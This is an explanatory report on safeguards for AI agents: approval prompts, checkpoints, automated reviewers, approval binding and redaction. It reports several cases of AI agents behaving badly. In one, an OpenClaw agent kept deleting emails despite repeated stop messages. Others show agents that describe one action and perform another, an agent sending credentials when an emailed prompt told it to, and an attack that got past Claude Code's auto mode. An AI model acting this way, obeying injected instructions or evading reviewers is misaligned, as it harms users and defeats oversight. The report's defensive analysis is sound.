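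Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The spending category covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass, so "never" would have blocked both and "allow" would have permitted both. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted, because every such action that day was overreach. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

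The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. The time saved, after counting the time spent writing the rules, was 13 seconds, which could be due to chance. Participants felt about equally in control whichever system they used, so a firm couldn't discover the weaker protection by asking staff how in control they felt.

Narrower rules might let users settle more decisions in advance. For example, if a user keeps approving emails to one colleague, the software could offer to allow that recipient and continue to ask about others. But many Claude Code users have written rules so broad that almost any command runs without approval.

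A third group in the study saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. All seven overreach actions were among the ten, yet this group blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw all eighteen prompts. This suggests that people don't automatically look harder at the prompts that remain. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts might still help in a long session.

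### Why people stop 60% in one experiment and 14% in another

The 59.6% looks hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that 1,053 testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. Both figures can be right, because the two groups faced very different tasks:

- The people supervising the simulated day read plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The testers had to interpret a command.
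- More than a third of the simulated assistant's actions were overreach, so people had frequent reminders that it might misbehave. Each tester met one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones.
- Someone can refuse a lounge pass just because they don't want one. Refusing a dangerous command requires recognising the danger.

Even within the simulated day, people blocked some kinds of action far more often than others. Among people who judged every action, 79% blocked the public post about travelling, but only 12% blocked an unrequested phone call to the airport. The average of 59.6% therefore depends heavily on which seven actions the researcher chose.

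The four-screen study fits this pattern. With the short description, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests when every second request was unsafe. A catch rate depends on the prompt and the setting, so a firm can't apply a study's rate to its own staff. For a programmer absorbed in a long job and shown raw commands, 13.6% is probably the better guide. For someone buying a train ticket through an assistant that states the price, 59.6% may be closer, though that rate would probably fall once overreach became rare.

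### Plans, checkpoints and interruptions

In Anthropic's usage data, people reject plans much more often than single requests, and timing may partly explain why. The user sees a plan before the agent has done anything, so rejecting it wastes no work. The plan also describes the whole job, so if the agent misunderstood the auditor's request and proposed to attach every invoice, the clerk could see the mistake at once.

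But a plan can't cover what the agent encounters later. In the report.csv case, the agent would honestly have planned to send totals, and the clerk would have been right to approve that. The supplier's note changed the agent's behaviour afterwards. Approving a plan helps catch misunderstandings and any overreach stated in the plan, but prompt injection needs a check closer to the moment the agent acts.

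Checkpoints during the job are a compromise between one early question and constant prompts. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for scheduling them, because small errors accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step job has only a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. They observed that people tended to check the work, search for the first wrong step, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. The model schedules checkpoints to minimise the expected time for this whole sequence, using the chance that each step is right and the times needed to check, to find an error and to redo a step. Adding checkpoints increases the time spent checking but reduces the amount of work to redo.

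In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

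These figures measure time, and participants could repair every error. Preventing harm may require a different schedule. An early checkpoint saves the most work, but if the last step is sending an email that nobody can recall, the most important check comes immediately before it. A schedule that minimised only time might omit that check. Zhou and colleagues recognise that a fuller model would have to include safety and the real consequences of errors.

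As Claude Code users gain experience, they seem to partly replace advance permission with watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder reports that over their first 750 or so sessions, users go from running about 20% of sessions without approvals to more than 40%, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic warns that this works only if the user is technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course, and that it becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in teams. It also requires the agent to stop when told.

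### When the answer doesn't control what happens

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, did not stop to ask for approval before acting on an email inbox. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected it to the inbox. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue's summary of the instruction as "Confirm before acting". Willison reproduces the fuller wording, which asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's prompt. Yue says the instruction was lost when the prompt was shortened.

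The agent began deleting emails and carried on after Yue sent four messages in four minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue had to intervene physically, after losing hundreds of emails according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

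That seems too harsh, because the instruction looked like an approval step and had worked like one. But it was only text in the prompt, and no software blocked deletions until someone approved them. The same weakness appears in the 290 file-damage reports. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those the instruction had been lost when the software shortened a long session, so even a better model could not have obeyed it. The remedy is to build the approval step into the software that carries out the deletion, and to provide a stop control that shuts the agent down without its cooperation.

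An approval can also come too late. Before Claude Code starts work in a project folder, it asks whether the user trusts that folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, the project's settings took effect while Claude Code was starting up, so answering no would have been too late. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying reading the project's settings until the user accepts. A tool that runs on someone else's server may also change after the user has approved it, and the original approval then covers software the user never saw.

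Finally, an agent may describe one action and carry out another. This happens when the agent writes the text on the approval screen, or when the software treats one approval as permission for a whole session. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with online payments, where European rules require an approval code to work only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. They examined ten systems for running agents and were able to test eight of them for this problem. In four of those eight, the action could change between approval and execution.

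They built a gateway, on a separate computer from the agent, that binds each approval to its effect:

1. The gateway receives the tool call and stores an exact record of it.
2. It writes the approval screen from that record, keeping any explanation by the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a code derived from the record.
4. The gateway carries out the stored call, once, and ignores any later version from the agent.

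In tests, binding each approval to a specific action stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an old approval. The same attempts always succeeded when one approval covered a whole session. This part of the protection works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The screen works only if someone reads it. The study had no human participants, so 15 current language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of the attacks when shown only the agent's description, and 98% when shown a screen written from the actual call. In one example, the agent added a hidden recipient to an email and didn't mention it in the description. All 15 models approved the email when shown that description and refused it when shown the accurate screen.

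The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the accurate screen, but none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text instead of a real message, and without them the rate would be about 2%. These results don't show how people would perform. In a simulation of a careful approver, the accurate screen cut successful attacks from 54% to 3%. It made no difference for a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, but when the researchers also removed the agent's explanation, the rate fell to 5%. Both simulated approvers follow rules the researchers wrote, but the result is a good reason to keep the agent's explanation off the screen, or at least away from the buttons.

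The phone added no measurable protection over an equally trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer, though attackers could not tamper with that screen in the tests. Binding also does little against an agent that keeps asking. Even when the number of requests was limited, repeated prompts eventually got the simulated person to approve in 45% to 60% of trials.

Binding would not have protected the supplier data in report.csv either. The gateway would have accurately shown an email to the auditor with that attachment and, after approval, sent exactly that email. The clerk would still have needed to know where the rows came from.

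## Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode might have caught the report.csv email, because it can read the agent's earlier commands as well as the final request. Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

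### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes these steps for each tool call:

1. Ordinary rules come first. Calls that only read or search files go ahead, and so do edits inside the project folder and anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
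3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the call again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer stands.
4. An allowed call runs. A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

After the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, it ends the job.

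The second look trades some safety for convenience. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreach. Adding the second look cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised missed overreach to 17%. If ten in every 10,000 actions were harmful, the second look would let through about one more of them and avoid about 800 wrong blocks.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell without the results whether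 the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

A specific request from the user overrides most of the blocking rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit it to overwrite a branch's history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite the history does. A few rules apply whatever the user asks. For example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to send secrets to an outside destination.

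*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI released for Codex in April. Codex runs in a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds another way in four of those seven cases and asks the user in three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

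| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Reading, searching and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | User's messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

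OpenAI's documentation says that Auto-review can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Auto-review sees tool results, so it can check where a job number came from, but an attacker who controls those results can try to influence it. OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands.

### How much overreach the reviewers catch

Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% miss rate itself, using 52 real cases of overreach from its own employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed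 code change as permission to overwrite history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the first version of auto mode on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk wasn't, and judged the 253 changes that agents then tried to make. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe changes, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file.

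But the reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked about 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks its verdicts were no better than guesses.

The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so the 81% miss rate does not represent everyday use. Anthropic has since moved most reviews to a newer model and given the reviewer more context. It exempts edits in the project folder from review because users can inspect them later through version control. That works for ordinary source code, but the inspection may come too late if another program acts on the edited file first.

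In OpenAI's own test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach cases. Those cases were synthetic, so the result doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode. There is a little evidence from real use. In July, after GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this was most common when Codex ran with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). This would be expected if the safeguards work, but it can't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's.

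### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It started with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

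Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, which is a serious limitation. If the software flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and about seven with auto mode, even though auto mode looks much safer in the flagged sample. The real flagging rates might instead favour auto mode, but Anthropic doesn't give them. It also doesn't say how many sessions it graded, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

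Users also chose their mode at the time, and Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People who took that advice did their most dangerous work in manual mode, so serious harm would be more common there even if the two modes were equally safe. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because people may give auto mode longer jobs, with more chances for something to go wrong in each session.

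The grading could also favour auto mode. The reviewer's typical mistake is to infer consent where there was none. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will class some of the harm that the reviewer let through as requested, and the 2.4% will not include that harm.

The comparison therefore only weakly supports auto mode. The experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, is better evidence despite its artificial setting. Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly assigning the default mode to users and checking a random sample of all their sessions.

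### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British AI safety company attacked auto mode with Anthropic's cooperation. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo tested it again.

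Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks had already been studied, but the reviewer also improved on a set it had never seen. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo's account gives no miss rates. Both companies have a stake in the results, Apollo because it hopes to run more such campaigns for AI developers.

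Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
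|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so zero successful attacks with one is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. Auto-review made a much larger difference, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. The Claude test was also smaller than its number of runs suggests, because many runs repeated the same scenarios. There were only 72 different scenarios, and zero successes across them is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

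The 5.83% figure may be out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July. On 5 August, OpenAI released safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking skills (Vaughan, 2026, *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*).

Three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got harmful code past auto mode with Opus 5. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three of five runs, and that two variants worked in three and four of five. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the score of zero, but it shows that a perfect score on a fixed set guarantees little about attacks outside it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, points out that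 the reviewer blocked this command after allowing the program to start.

### One reviewer for everyone

People don't all make the same mistakes. If an attacker shows the same dangerous command to 1,000 users, and each is as likely to refuse it as the testers were (13.6%), about 864 will approve it. The other 136 or so will refuse, and some of them may report it.

A reviewer with an 89% catch rate does far better on average, letting through 110 per 1,000. But most users now rely on the same model with much the same instructions. If that model wrongly approves a command, it may do so for nearly all 1,000 users, without asking any of them. Rehberger's mixed results suggest that its decisions vary more than that. Still, a determined attacker can get the same software and try attacks until one works, so the average catch rate overstates the protection against them.

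One repair to a shared reviewer protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic could fix the weaknesses Apollo found by updating the reviewer, which is much easier than changing every user's habits.

Asking a person as well may not catch many of the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

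Users also lose track of what the agent is doing. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but the reviewer's most dangerous mistakes are the actions it wrongly allowed, which run without a prompt. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, which can also reveal misunderstandings to the user. Three blocks in a row trigger a prompt, but by then the user may not have followed the work for hours.

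Some users may not know that a model is making the decision. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, even though they had chosen "Needs approval". They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for Auto-review, which was off by default.

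### Harm contained in the request

Both reviewers judge an action partly by whether the user asked for it, so they can miss harm in the request itself. If the clerk tells the agent to delete last year's invoices, unaware that the firm has to keep them, the reviewers might not stop the deletion because the clerk requested it. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions wouldn't count this as unrequested harm either.

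In *SEAM* (November 2026), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues studied a version of this problem by building 600 tasks in which the request and each screen are harmless but the combination isn't. In one, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

General-purpose models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, went ahead with the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22%. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they completed only 24% to 84% of the safe versions of the tasks, while the other models completed at least 92%.

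Many of the agents had detected the danger. When the researchers showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the answer from those with reasoning switched on was to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in more than four fifths of those cases their answer when asked directly had been to stop. In at least 81% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in its reasoning before it confirmed the action.

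The study tested agents rather than separate reviewers, but if anything it supports using a reviewer, because the models did much better when their only job was to judge. Trębacz and colleagues argue similarly for Auto-review, saying that an agent under pressure to finish may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

However, the models that judged well had access to all the relevant pages. Auto mode's reviewer would be shown a booking that matched the request, but not the page about Mei's pregnancy, because Anthropic withholds tool results to protect the reviewer from attackers. Auto-review has access to such results, but it might not connect them. When Zhou, Xiong and colleagues paused a DeepSeek agent just before the final click and asked it whether to continue, its answer was to stop in only 2% to 14% of the harmful tasks where the crucial fact was in an earlier email.

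This limitation matters more as automated reviewers spread beyond programming. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but its published safety figures cover only Claude Code.

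## Redaction: removing secrets and personal details before the agent sees them

Redaction could have limited the damage from the report.csv email even if both the clerk and an automated reviewer had missed the attack. If software had masked the suppliers' account numbers before the agent opened the invoices, the auditor would have received placeholders instead.

### How a redaction step works

The redaction software sits between the firm's data and the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. It works in four steps:

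1. It searches the text for items to hide.
2. It replaces each one with a placeholder, such as ACCOUNT_1, and records the real value in a table on the firm's own system.
3. The model works with the placeholders and may use them in a tool call.
4. The software looks up the real values and puts them back before the tool runs or the user reads the answer.

There are three main ways to find the items:

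- Pattern rules search for a fixed shape, such as a sort code followed by eight digits. They are fast and predictable, but Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, point out that a rule for US phone numbers fails on British ones. People's names have no fixed shape at all.
- Named-entity models learn from labelled examples to pick out people, places and organisations. They can find a name that nobody listed in advance, but they do worse on text unlike their training data, such as text in another language.
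- General language models use context, so they can tell Jordan the person from Jordan the country. They are slower, and if another company hosts the model, the firm has to send it the unredacted text first.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared four redaction designs on 100 short synthetic CVs, each containing nine personal details. Pattern rules caught 88.9% of the details when supplied with the identity of each CV's owner. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that uses a named-entity model, caught all of them, and so did two hybrids that combined such a model with pattern rules. The faster hybrid took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while a typical call to a language model takes about nine seconds, so speed is not a good reason to use pattern rules alone.

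The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the named-entity model's whole advantage over the pattern rules comes from five names. The rules missed only the names of referees, and the 100 CVs shared just five of those, always in the same layout. The researchers expect every design to miss some items in real documents.

### Where redaction has to act

Sensitive items can reach the model, or a copy of its prompt, in several ways:

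- in the user's message
- in files the agent opens or retrieves
- in tool results, such as the output of a command
- in memory, meaning notes the agent saves and reloads in later sessions
- in logs, where the firm and the model's provider may keep prompts and replies

Redacting only the user's message would achieve almost nothing in the invoice task, because the clerk's request contains no account numbers. They are all in the files the agent opens later.

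*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from coding. An agent lists the programs running on a computer, and the output includes the key to a cloud service. The key becomes part of the prompt and is sent again with every later request, even though nobody typed it into the conversation. A simple pattern rule could miss the key because it sits inside a longer expression.

Logs need protection too, but redacting only the logs still lets the provider receive the original data. Yashwant and colleagues recommend redacting before the call to the model, so that the provider and the logs receive the same masked text.

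A firm can also withhold whole documents by labelling them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a firm's emails and files, is supposed to skip emails labelled confidential if the firm has set that rule. In January 2026, Microsoft found that the rule wasn't working in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* confirmed that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails in those folders. Microsoft has since changed the configuration for customers worldwide. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the folders presumably held whole threads, including emails from other people.

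Microsoft says the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. But OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), another entry with an AI-generated summary, describes privacy breaches. Microsoft's account seems more reliable on this point, because users had written the emails themselves. The safeguard still failed, because Copilot processed emails that firms had told it not to process.

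Labels also depend on someone applying them. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that is. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive files and emails out of its Cowork agent's answers even if nobody has labelled them. The estimated date is January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Protection would then depend less on people labelling files, but the software that classifies them would miss some.

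### The chance of missing at least one item

A high catch rate per item can still leave most documents exposed. If a document contains k sensitive items and the software catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it catches them all is r^k. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore

1 − r^k

If redaction software catches 95% of sensitive items, and its misses are independent, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least one item out of 20. To bring that chance below 5%, the software would need to catch about 99.7% of items.

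This figure matters most when a single miss does most of the damage, as with a password. For supplier contact details, where the loss grows with each contact exposed, the expected number of misses is more useful. That number is k(1 − r), or one item in this example, whether or not the misses are independent.

In practice, misses usually aren't independent, because a detector tends to miss the same type of item repeatedly. A rule written for British account numbers will miss every foreign supplier's account number. In the CV test, the formula predicts that pattern rules would leave something exposed in about 65% of documents. They did so in all 100, because each CV had one referee and the rules missed every referee's name. The same number of misses could have been confined to 12 CVs.

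Xia and Park's data show the same pattern. They planted 852 credentials, such as passwords and keys, in 200 synthetic agent sessions. A redactor that used typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of them, which works out at exactly one per session. The formula would again have predicted fewer affected sessions, about 68%. The researchers built both data sets, so real documents won't be so regular. Still, a firm can't rely on the formula without knowing which types of item its detector misses.

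Dependence between occurrences can also help, because once software has found a supplier's name in one place, it can search for it everywhere else. SlotGuard does this by keeping a record of each value and its variants. It leaked none of the 852 planted credentials, though some of its rules may suit these better than real ones.

### How well current models redact

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model entries on 200 documents, including medical notes, contracts, computer code and logs. The researchers, who work at A10 Networks, marked some items, such as passwords, as mandatory to redact and others as dependent on context.

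The score divides the amount of mandatory material the model hides by the number of mandatory items plus any penalties. Penalties apply for hiding harmless text and for hiding only part of a context-dependent item, but normally not for leaving such an item visible or hiding it cleanly. A perfect score is 1.

The score penalises a model for hiding harmless text as well as for missing mandatory items, so it doesn't measure the share of mandatory items the model catches. Suppose a document has ten mandatory items. A model that hides all ten but also hides parts of four harmless passages scores 10/14, or 0.71. A model that hides only seven and touches nothing else scores 0.70, though a firm worried about leaks would much prefer the first model.

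Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released for redaction, scored 0.58 on the full set. The best score, 0.71, came from large general-purpose models that used file-editing tools. On a subset of 48 documents, the best of these, GPT-5.4, scored 0.81, and people scored 0.77.

The human score reflects the choice most of the 85 recruited people made for each character, not how a typical person would score. These people weren't professional redactors, and they lost points mainly by hiding too much or marking items imprecisely. The subset excluded code, logs and command output, which coding agents handle constantly. GPT-5.4's results were uneven, with scores of 0.69 or less on a fifth of the documents.

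On average, people hid 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some hid nearly all of the latter, and others hid hardly any. This is a problem for any redaction tool, because what it should hide depends on who will receive the data and why. The agent needs some way to tell suppliers apart when it reconciles invoices, but the auditor doesn't need to know who they are. RedactionBench gives the model each document without the user's request, so it can't test whether the model hides the right details for the task.

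A written policy can supply some of the missing context. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) paired 514 texts, mostly corporate and government emails, with 187 policies on what to keep confidential. They broke the texts into 8,053 facts, including ones a reader could only infer, and measured how many sensitive facts each model removed and how many harmless ones it kept. The table gives the range across 11 models.

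| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words and phrases | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Rewriting the text once | 47–72% | 49–75% |
| Rewriting it twice | 57–81% | 38–65% |

Masking did badly because the remaining text can still reveal a fact after its most obvious words are removed. An email about financing a block of flats may still reveal the plan after the names are masked. A reader may also be able to identify a person from what remains. Rewriting removed more of the sensitive facts, but the setting that removed the most (80.9%) kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

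Jeon and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may offer a better balance. They used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge which facts remained after redaction. It made few mistakes in their checks, but they acknowledge that a judge trained on the original emails might reproduce a fact from its training data that the redacted version no longer reveals, which would make redaction look less effective than it is.

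### When redaction breaks the task

An agent can fail because redaction hides something it needs. Xia and Park gave four models 200 short synthetic tasks under different kinds of redaction. Generic redaction, for example, replaced a file's location with the word PATH. Typed placeholders kept more detail about what each item was. SlotGuard also keeps the item's shape. If a file were named layoff_bob.pdf, SlotGuard would replace its location with one that keeps the "legal" folder and the .pdf ending but leaves out Bob's name. It replaces a password or key with a fake one in the same format.

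| Model | No redaction | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction probably wouldn't cause the same near-total failure in ordinary office work, where fewer steps depend on exact file locations. But an office agent's errors could be harder to notice. In Yashwant and colleagues' design, a person's full name and first name get different placeholders, so one person can look like two. If the same happened to a supplier whose name varies between invoices, the clerk's script might fail to match a payment and report a wrong total.

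Detectors can also hide harmless words. The CV test needed a list of exceptions to stop its named-entity model from treating "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person's name.

In the invoice example, whose figures are invented, exposed data cost £5,000 over 1,000 runs and wrong totals cost £4,000. Suppose redaction cuts the loss from each exposed file from £500 to £100, saving £4,000. If confusing placeholders also raise the share of wrong totals from 2% to 4%, and the clerk still catches half, wrong totals will cost £4,000 more. The total loss would still be £9,000, but suppliers would be better protected and the firm would bear more of the loss itself.

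Realistic substitutes are another way to keep the text useful. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that swaps personal details for invented ones of the same type and restores the originals in the answer. In 100 test queries, a model instructed to recover the originals recovered none. The drawback is that if the software fails to restore an account number in a payment request, somebody might try to pay the invented one, because it looks real. A placeholder such as ACCOUNT_1 would make the error obvious.

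### The table of real values

To restore the redacted values later, the software has to store them. An intruder could then steal one table of account numbers that the software has already extracted and sorted, instead of searching hundreds of invoices for them. Redaction of this kind moves some of the risk from the model's provider to the firm's own system.

Using a separate table for each session limits how much one theft can expose. SlotGuard does this and keeps the table on the user's side. But once the table is deleted at the end of a session, any placeholders in the agent's memory are useless, so a firm that wants long-running agents has a reason to keep the table longer.

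The software also needs rules about where it may restore values. If it restored them in every outgoing message, it would put the suppliers' account numbers back into report.csv just before emailing the file to the auditor. SlotGuard restores values only for approved actions on the user's own system, and checks that each placeholder is genuine and of the expected type. It rejected all 64 invalid requests in one test and safely handled 23 of 24 harder cases.

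### Never giving the agent the credential

It is often better to keep passwords and keys in software outside the sandbox, which logs in on the agent's behalf, than to redact them. An agent that sends email needs the mail server to accept its message, but it doesn't need to read the password.

Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords, and never enter the virtual machine (a simulated separate computer) where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine instead gets a token that has narrower permissions and works only for that session. Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. No detector has to recognise the credential, so the missed-item formula doesn't apply.

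In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee what looked like a normal request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary instructions with one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude could read the credentials and sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that, because the instruction came from the user, only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

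Redacting the prompt might not have stopped it either, because a command can send a file to a server without the contents passing through the model. SlotGuard, for example, only aims to protect data from the model's provider.

Withholding a credential from an agent doesn't prevent misuse of the access it provides. If a token allows payments, the agent can pay the wrong supplier without knowing any password, so the token's permissions should be as narrow as the task allows. Withholding also doesn't work for information the agent has to read, such as invoice amounts it needs to add up.

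### Secrets in AI-assisted code

Developers sometimes write passwords and keys into code and publish them by mistake. According to GitGuardian's *the state of secrets sprawl 2026*, in 2025 people added 28.65 million new secrets to public code on the code-hosting site GitHub, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. The number of code changes published on GitHub rose faster, by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6%.

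Changes made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public changes. This doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, because people may use it more for projects that need keys to connect to outside services, or for larger changes, which are more likely to contain a secret. GitGuardian also stresses that developers still decide what to accept and publish.

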